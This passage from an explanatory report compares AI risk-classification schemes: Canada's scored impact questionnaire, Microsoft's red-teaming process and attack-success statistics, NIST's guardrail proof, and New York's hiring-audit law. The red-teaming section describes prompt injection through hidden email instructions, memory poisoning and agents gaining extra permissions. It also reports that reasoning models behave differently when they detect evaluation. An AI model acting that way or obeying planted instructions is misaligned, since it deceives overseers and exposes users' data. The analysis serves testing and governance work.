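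An organisation borrowing this system could have someone without a stake in the tool check the tier before the project goes ahead, or at least review a sample of the uses that escaped the presumption. It could also ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process, rather than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the first is much easier to tell, while the second can be very hard. The broader test would clearly have covered the applicant-rating tool. It would also cover many harmless tools, so an organisation that adopts it needs lighter duties for some of them, and probably more than two tiers. Another option is to calculate the tier from a scored questionnaire instead of leaving the final judgement to the person classifying the tool, although that person may still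 fill in the answers.

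## How Canada scores a proposed system with a questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), to set a proposed system's tier. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in March 2019, has required departments since April 2020 to complete the AIA before putting a new automated decision system into use. The answers carry points, and the total places the system in one of four tiers, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The tier determines many of the safeguards the department must provide.

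### Which systems need an assessment

The Directive applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only give an officer a summary, a score or a recommendation. A tool that rates job applicants would therefore need an AIA in Canada, even though a US agency might keep the same tool out of the high-impact tier by showing that its officials decide independently.

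Software that follows human-written rules also needs an assessment if it replaces or assists someone's judgement, but not if it only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Pilots need an assessment as soon as their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

The Directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems and any system from before April 2020 that has not been significantly modified since.

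### How the answers become a level

The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire, recommends in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* that a team from several disciplines fill it in. The team should do so at the start of the design phase, when the result can still influence the design, and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system as built. The department running the programme then publishes the second version in English and French.

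The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures that reduce the risk.

| Part | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs or learns in use |
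| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, data quality |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who was consulted, and at what stage |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Audit trails, appeals, privacy, checks on data |
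| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The raw impact score measures risk before any credit for safeguards. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score is unchanged. The result is called the current score, and its percentage of the 169 possible points determines the system's level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III and above 75% is Level IV.

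Suppose a department proposes a system that recommends whether to approve benefit applications, and the system's raw score is 54%, or about 91 points. If the system earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79.2%), its score stays at 54%, which is Level III. One more mitigation point, for a total of 62 (80.5%), would lower the score to 0.85 × 54 = 45.9%, which is Level II.

The deduction can lower the level of any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59%. It can also move systems in the lower half of Level IV, those with raw scores below about 88%, to Level III.

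### What each level requires

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these requirements, among others:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One qualified expert, with published findings | As Level II | Two qualified experts, with published findings |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
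| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

The largest change is from Level II to Level III, because a Level III system cannot make the final decision by itself. With the extra mitigation point, the benefits system above would avoid both this restriction and the need for the deputy head's approval.

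The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, so a department applying it needs to check the details against the new text. Requirements for peer review and human involvement still increase with a system's impact level. The proposals in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) would have extended notice to Level I and required an assistant deputy minister to approve Level I and II systems.

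Departments must test for bias at every level. Under the 2023 text, a department must develop processes before launch to test the data and the underlying model for "unintended biases" and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. The 2024 proposals added tests for accuracy and infringements of human rights. As in the NIST framework, the department must choose its own measure of bias and pass mark.

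From Level II upwards, the department also completes a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for assessing how a project might affect different groups. Under the 2024 proposals, this analysis would cite data where possible, preferably broken down by factors such as gender, age, disability and race, and identify any gaps. That could help the department decide which groups to compare in its bias tests.

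### When a department has to score the system again

A department must update its AIA on a schedule it sets itself, and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, affect many people, or operate in a fast-changing environment.

The scope guide lists changes that bring a system from before April 2020 under the Directive, including better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients, and use for a related or entirely different service. Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to another host do not count, nor does retraining a model if it doesn't significantly affect the system's analytical capabilities or functioning. The list is also a reasonable guide for newer systems, which need an updated AIA after a significant modification.

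The retraining exemption spares departments a lot of paperwork, but someone has to measure the retrained model's behaviour to know whether the exemption applies. The list also omits drift, because drift happens without anyone modifying the system. A department would have to discover it through monitoring or at the next scheduled review.

### An immigration tool that just reached Level II

Canada's immigration department has published an AIA for its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns associated with adverse outcomes in past applications. The tool flags new applications that match these patterns so staff can prioritise them for checks such as phone calls, site visits or interviews. A copy of the assessment in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, shows a raw score of 34, a mitigation score of 34 and a result of Level II.

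Those points come from an older questionnaire, which had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The assessed tool scored 34 of 126 risk points, or 27%, just inside Level II. Its mitigation score was 74% of the maximum, too low for the deduction.

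The department answered that the algorithm would be secret, which added three points. It also answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, and that the project needed no new policy authority, neither of which added points. Without the three points for secrecy, the raw score would have been 31, or 24.6%, and the tool would have been at Level I.

Three more points for mitigation would have had the same effect. The mitigation score would have risen to 37, just above 80% of the maximum, and the deduction would have lowered the raw score from 34 to 28.9, which is 22.9% of the maximum. That would have placed the system at Level I, where the department would not have had to obtain a peer review, notify applicants or complete the Gender-based Analysis Plus.

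In another case, the deduction did not change the level. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that handles federal purchasing and pay, published an AIA with a raw score of 54 points, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 46. The AIA apparently covers an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases, which is listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The department reached the minimum mitigation score for the deduction, but 54 of 126 points is 43%, so the system was at Level II with or without it.

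### Whether departments comply

There seems to be no public count of systems running without a required assessment. In autumn 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed to "increase and verify" compliance by having a senior official in each department sign a report confirming it. The Secretariat would have published a yearly summary.

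The Government of Canada dropped both ideas after the consultation. According to its official report on the consultation, *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), some participants objected that publishing a summary wouldn't improve compliance. The Secretariat also concluded that Canada's chief information officer has no power to monitor compliance, which is the job of each department's head. However, the current AIA page still lists "overseeing departmental compliance" as a responsibility of that officer's own office. Participants also called for an independent regulator or oversight body, which the government left for a broader policy update.

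The June 2025 amendments were milder. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes them as strengthening transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The questionnaire now has more detailed questions and more space to explain the answers, which should make a published Algorithmic Impact Assessment easier to challenge.

Enforcement is uncertain too. The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to impose consequences for non-compliance under the law on financial administration. But in a legal article that uses this Directive as its example, Mabkhout writes that government directives are not truly legally binding.

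A new public register may make missing assessments easier to find. By late November 2025, the government had released a first version of its AI Register, compiled from AIAs and other sources, such as access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A researcher could look for registered systems that have no published AIA, though some would not need one because they play no part in administrative decisions.

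### Is a score better than a judgement?

The best reason to use a scored questionnaire is that it makes disagreements specific. Two teams that assess the same benefits system can compare their answers line by line and find, for example, that they disagree about whether its decisions are reversible. Two officials who instead have to judge whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision may have much less to compare if they disagree.

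Publication also lets outsiders examine individual answers. Anyone who doubts that the immigration tool is easy to explain can find the answer to that question and see that it added no points to the tool's score. The US health department justified its classification of the migrant children's tool in two sentences, so critics have much less to examine.

Scores can only be compared within one version of the questionnaire, though. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage employment insurance work show 30 points and Level I, but its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool for reducing a backlog in the same programme show only 27 points and Level II. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used versions with different maximum scores. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reports that the Secretariat has changed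 the scoring over time and calls the AIA a work in progress.

The scores also depend on what the project team chooses to report. Officials who want a system can answer in its favour, as they can under the US rules. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site also lets users run the questionnaire as often as they like, which helps them find answers that lower the level as much as it helps them improve the design. Peer review might catch a doubtful answer, and the 2024 proposals would have had the experts review the AIA as well as the system. But a system that scores low enough for Level I doesn't get a peer review.

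The instruction to "select the lowest score option" when a team doesn't know the answer to a question makes this worse. It is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it rewards teams for not knowing the answers to risk questions. A department that buys a system and never finds out how the vendor trained it could score lower than one that asked. OMB's rule for the US inventory is better because it tells agencies to list a use if they are unsure whether they should.

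The weights are also hard to defend. Data can contribute 55 points and impact only 52. A system with the worst possible answers to every question about impact and the decision would get 60 points, or 35.5%, if it scored nothing elsewhere. That would put it at Level II, where it may decide without a human. Such a system is unlikely, because serious decisions about people usually involve personal data and other risks that add points. Still, adding up the points allows a harmless answer about data to offset a serious one about someone's rights. The US list of presumed high-impact uses avoids this because one serious feature is enough for a system to be presumed high-impact.

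The government has known for some time that the scoring needs attention. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* left that work to future reviews, and the fourth review postponed it again.

The 15% deduction is the hardest part to justify, because it lets safeguards lower the level that is supposed to determine which safeguards a system needs. It does give departments a reason to add safeguards early, and a well-protected system does pose less risk. But a department could score its benefits system at Level III during design, add audit trails and privacy measures, and score it again before launch at Level II. The system would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, even though an audit trail can't replace that person. The threshold also doesn't depend on which safeguards are missing. A department could consult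 nobody, lose all 10 points for consultation, and still qualify with 67 of 77.

An organisation that borrows the questionnaire can avoid this by setting the level from the raw score alone. It can still use the mitigation score later to help decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

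## How Microsoft red teams generative AI products

Microsoft also sorts AI projects with a questionnaire. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and a tool uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Depending on the answers, the release may also go to the company's AI Red Team, which has existed since 2018 and attacks the product to test it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the review process, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works.

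### How a release reaches the red team

The requirements come from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy from 2019 that the company has recently rebuilt. One chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops, and a new one covers applications that it gets from other companies and deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or chatbots that hold personal conversations.

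A product team must first work out whether any capability or use of its technology calls for extra assessment. It then lists the risks, measures them and adds safeguards. This risk assessment serves as an impact assessment, and specialists from outside the team review the results before release. Employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review between July 2025 and June 2026. As in Canada, the people who want the release supply the answers, though Microsoft has added quality checks to the process.

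A release also gets a "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict someone's human rights

These criteria are broader than the US government's "principal basis" test. A tool that only gives advice can meet Microsoft's criteria if bad advice could injure someone. The reviewers received more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, and over 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features.

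The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as the year before. One operation can cover several products, but the team can't attack most of the 2,500 releases. It concentrates on new and high-impact technology, while product teams test the rest, partly with central tools. Microsoft doesn't say exactly how the team chooses. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) was more specific about some products, stating that review and red teaming covered every flagship model added to Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, the company's family of small language models. A rule that names classes of product is easier to apply consistently than one that depends on what seems new.

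Outside organisations also test some products. Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten firms with general red-teaming expertise, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons.

Microsoft has described how Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings from a user's work account, went through this process. Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it can take actions. The reviewers and the red team identified three main risks: attackers could manipulate the agent, it could produce harmful content, and it could make mistakes. The product team ran its own tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also can't access data that the user can't. Microsoft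 released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

According to Microsoft, the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks. The case study doesn't give the number of attempts, the success rate or what the results were compared with, so a customer can learn which steps the company took but not how well the product performed.

### How the red team describes a test

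Bullwinkel and colleagues break each test down into the system, the actor, the technique, the weakness and the impact. Suppose the system is an AI assistant that summarises someone's emails. The actor is a scammer who sends a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant. The technique is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. The weakness is that language models often have difficulty distinguishing their user's instructions from the material they are processing. The impact might be the theft of private data.

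Testers start with an impact that would matter in the real world and work back to the ways someone could cause it. The same model might help write short stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, so testers couldn't tell which failures matter most from a list of attacks on the model alone.

The actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. In one operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias, using prompts that described people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. The testers generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. A user could get a stereotyped picture from such a prompt without trying to. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

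Another operation found a weakness that had little to do with AI, and that a red team would have missed if it had only tried to trick the model. A video-processing product used an outdated software component with a known type of flaw that might have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

Several of the paper's eight lessons follow from cases like these. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in different parts of a product. AI adds new security risks and makes old ones worse. Red teaming also differs from benchmarking, in which testers run many models on the same fixed set of questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare but only measure harms already defined, while red teamers can discover new ones.

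The team found harmful content harder to assess than ordinary security flaws, which are usually reproducible and easier to explain. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or whether everyone would agree that the answer is harmful.

### What automation and agents have changed

By the time of the 2025 paper, the team had moved from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. Its open-source tool PyRIT can generate variations of a prompt, run attacks and grade the answers. People still choose the risks, design attacks on whole products and judge difficult answers. For example, an AI grader can detect explicit sexual content fairly well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on human experts to assess answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

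Newer tools make it easier to repeat a test. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, which lets developers turn a red-team finding into a test that runs automatically whenever they change an agent. ASSERT, released in June, turns written rules for an agent's behaviour into tests. An organisation that uses such tools can recheck old failures with little effort, although the tests will only find the kinds of failure that someone thought to include.

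Agents have also given red teams more to test. Microsoft's planning method for agents now covers misuse of tools, agents that gain permissions they shouldn't have, interference between agents, and "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information that the agent later relies on. Testers therefore have to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote, because it might open a file and then refuse the request.

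Microsoft says its researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, behave differently when they detect that someone is evaluating them. An obviously artificial test may therefore not show how these models behave in normal use.

### What a written standard has to fix

If the insurer's claims chatbot has an attack success rate of 6% and a competing product's rate is 2%, the competing product isn't necessarily safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. All six authors work at Microsoft.

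To meet those conditions and decide from the result, an organisation needs to write down at least the following. The figures for the insurer are illustrative.

| Element | What the standard should state | Example for the claims chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version, connected tools and data, harms to look for | The launch version with access to claims files; disclosure of another customer's data |
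| Assumed attacker | Goal, skill, knowledge and resources | A customer with an ordinary account and a week to spend |
| Testers | Their independence from the product team and their access | Two outsiders who can read the chatbot's instructions but not the vendor's code |
| Attempts | Number of attack ideas, tries per idea, freedom to adapt | 30 ideas with ten tries each, then two days of unrestricted attack |
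| Grading | Definition of success, who applies it, and how often they are wrong | Any detail from another person's file counts; a person checks a sample of the automatic grades |
| Severity | Levels, with examples | Critical for medical details, low for a rude reply |
| Release | Results that block release, and who can overrule them | Any critical finding blocks release until the testers confirm the fix |
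| Retesting | What to repeat after a fix or other change | The successful attack, variants of it and the original 300 tries |

A test that looks thorough can still have the wrong scope. Chu and colleagues tested models with 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model can therefore get a high attack success rate by answering requests that the policy doesn't clearly prohibit.

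The number of tries can matter even more. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an older one, but their method had 392 chances to get a harmful answer to each request, while the older method had one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two medical treatments using the two-year survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other.

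The choice of grader can change which model looks safer. In figures from Andriushchenko and colleagues, a grader that followed fixed rules put the attack success rate at 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI grader put the rates at 64% and 36%.

Two graders can also be equally accurate overall and still give different results. If a system's true attack success rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

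measured rate = (share of real successes the grader catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a grader is right 80% of the time on each. On the first, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. When the true rate is low, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate. For example, if the true rate is 1% and the grader catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate is almost 6%.

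Microsoft has a written severity scale, the AI Security & Safety Bug Bar, which defines categories and levels for security flaws and harmful content. In 2025 the company classified 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability", so outside researchers often disagree with it about what counts as one.

Microsoft's account of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, shows how retesting can work. The team tested the model first without filters and then with them. It then added detectors for the remaining problem cases and ran an outside benchmark. In a final review, the team found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them. It made the filter more sensitive and accepted that the filter would also block some harmless images. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of this kind, which they call break-fix cycles, partly because a fix can introduce a new risk.

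### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts on the claims chatbot and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

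A 1% success rate is less reassuring than it may sound because attackers can try more than once. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and over a 99% chance in 500. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score on the insurer's test even though a patient attacker would probably break it in an afternoon.

Repeated tries had a large effect when Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2, an old Meta model. They gave it each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues 50 times and counted a request as successful if any try worked. Without any special attack method, 83% of the requests succeeded. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for single tries, but they used a different grader and different settings.

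The calculation for the chatbot also assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true. The insurer's testers tried 30 ideas ten times each, for 300 attempts. If all ten attempts at an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker's first 50 attempts have no chance of success, but the chatbot's replies teach them enough to have a 5% chance on each of the next 50. The attacker then has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), compared with 63% for 100 attempts at a constant 1%. Others can copy a method that works, and their first attempt may be almost certain to succeed until the company fixes the weakness.

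The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks from which to draw a random sample. It therefore makes sense for the organisation to run a fixed set of attacks on each version, so it can compare the results, and separately to give skilled testers time to adapt their attacks. The time and money those testers need for their first success may be more informative than a percentage.

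### How far published standards go

NIST's Generative AI Profile, the July 2024 supplement to its framework, covers red teaming more directly than the framework's Core does. It suggests red teaming for threats such as prompt injection, and distinguishes between exercises done by members of the public, experts, a combination of the two, and people working with AI. The profile links the quality of the results to the testers' background and expertise, but it doesn't set a number of attempts, a grading method or a pass mark.

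NIST's taxonomy of attacks is more useful for describing the assumed attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by features such as the stage of the system's life at which they happen and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's November 2026 draft focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them, which two teams could use to refer to exactly the same kind of attack in their reports. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

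ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, are developing a standard specifically for AI red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. They started the project in April 2025. Its planned scope includes terminology, the choice of risks and attack routes, and methods for planning and carrying out tests. Germany's standards body lists the project as an approved work item, which is an early stage.

Singapore proposed a companion standard on benchmarking and red teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. The draft, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, covers systems that answer text prompts with text. It is meant to include methods for interpreting results and good practices for documenting them, which could help with the grading problems above.

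The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires AI systems to undergo security testing before release and encourages companies to use independent testers, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in the requirement. Requiring tests also doesn't make two companies' tests comparable unless they use the same method.

### Whether red teaming counts as assurance

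Critics argue that red teaming varies too much to assure anyone that a product is safe. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed industry exercises and research and found that important questions remained about what the term means. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but say presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Sorelle Friedler and colleagues argued in 2023 that red teaming can't effectively assess the harms that arise once people use AI in society. Microsoft concedes part of the criticism, reporting that its own researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in commonly used red-teaming metrics.

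The usual reply is that red teaming finds failures but doesn't certify their absence. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt much red teaming from their criticism because it can serve as an "existence proof". If a tester gets the claims chatbot to reveal another customer's file, the insurer has a problem, however low the success rate or unusual the method. Variation between teams can even help, since different people look for failures in different places.

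This is a good defence of a report that lists failures, but it doesn't justify treating a report with no failures as a reason to launch. A company that does so is using red teaming as assurance, whether or not it uses the word. It therefore needs the written standard for assurance, as well as safeguards that limit the damage if an attack succeeds, such as Cowork's approval step and restricted access to data.

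### What NIST's proof adds

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that keep an AI system from doing what its operator forbids. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) had set out the argument as a manuscript, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026.

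The proof builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. Vassilev treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He then considers this statement about a forbidden prompt: "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". This statement must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them but only a limited number of programs of length n or less.

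Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a verified case, and outputs that prompt. The program can be very short, because only the number n in it changes, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program this short can output. This contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement. Vassilev gives a similar argument for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

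The proof doesn't show how to find a successful attack, how often attacks succeed or how much they cost, so the insurer can't use it to judge whether its chatbot is easy to break. There also seems to be a gap between the theorem and the conclusion about guardrails. The statement that the checker can't verify is about program length, which a filter doesn't need to know to block a prompt. A filter that refused everything would stop every attack, although it would make the product useless. A convincing impossibility result would have to cover guardrails that still let legitimate requests through.

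However, the practical conclusion doesn't depend on this proof. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some prompt exists that will elicit it. They conclude that defenders should try to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Vassilev has the same aim, according to NIST, and recommends constant red teaming, regular guardrail updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

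A red-team result can therefore go out of date even if the product stays the same. The insurer's chatbot may become much easier to attack on the day someone publishes a new method, so new attacks should trigger re-evaluation, as well as new versions.

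## How New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools

NIST and Canada both tell organisations to test for bias but let them choose the measure, whereas New York City specifies the measure. Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has measured its bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

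### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". According to the definition quoted by the trade news site CIO Dive, such a tool uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations:

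- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Suppose the insurer uses a tool to score résumés for a job in its claims department. The law covers the tool if the score counts for 60% of the decision and an interview for 40%, but apparently not if each counts for half, because the score then doesn't outweigh the interview. The federal government's "principal basis" test is broader, since a decision can have more than one principal basis.

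The employer decides whether its tool is covered, and it doesn't have to register the tool or explain the decision to anyone. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, described this as a loophole that lets companies avoid the law by claiming that a human is involved. Human involvement doesn't always exempt a tool, because a recruiter who simply approves its ranking is still relying on it alone. But an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

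### What the employer has to do

The employer's main duty is to obtain the audit. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor.

The audit normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool assessed real applicants. These can come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on this pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the summary has to include the reason and the source of the test data.

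Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the data used, the number of applicants in each group, the results, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must keep the summary posted for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. It can do so on its website, in the job posting, or by mail or email. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process if one is available, but the rule doesn't require employers to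 offer one, so the firm overstates the rule when it describes a right to "opt out" of the tool.

An employer that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### How the audit measures bias

If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's **selection rate**, the share of the group that the tool moves forward or puts in a given class. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates each group's **scoring rate**, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's **impact ratio** is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

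The auditor does this for two sex categories, seven race and ethnicity categories, and the 14 intersectional categories that combine them, such as Asian women. An audit can therefore contain 23 impact ratios. The intersectional figures matter because a tool can treat men and women equally overall, and Black and white applicants equally overall, while rejecting most Black women. The audit doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy.

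The insurer's tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women at the selection rates used earlier (40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women), which is below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, which comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

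A ratio of 0.75 may just be chance if the groups are small. A common check divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of variation to expect if the tool treated both groups alike:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, which is 0.35. The result is z = 0.10/0.067 ≈ 1.5. By convention, statisticians call a difference significant when z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the insurer's about 14% of the time.

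With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and unchanged selection rates, z is about 4.7. Chance would produce a difference this large only about three times in a million. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
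| 4,000 of 10,000 | 3,400 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 8.8 | No | Yes |

The last row shows the opposite problem. The tool passes the four-fifths threshold, but the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, and 600 more women would have advanced if they had been selected at the same rate as men. An organisation that writes its own bias test should therefore report the ratio, the result of a significance test and the number of people in each group. New York requires the group sizes, so readers can run the significance test themselves, but it doesn't require the auditor to run one.

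Small groups can make impact ratios unreliable, even in the city's own examples. In one, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. But because the limit is a percentage, it doesn't reliably remove small samples. In the city's other example, which has only 168 applicants with known sex and race, a group of four men is 2.4% of the data and stays in. Those four men are also tied for the highest scoring rate, which is the rate the other groups are compared with.

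### What a good ratio can hide

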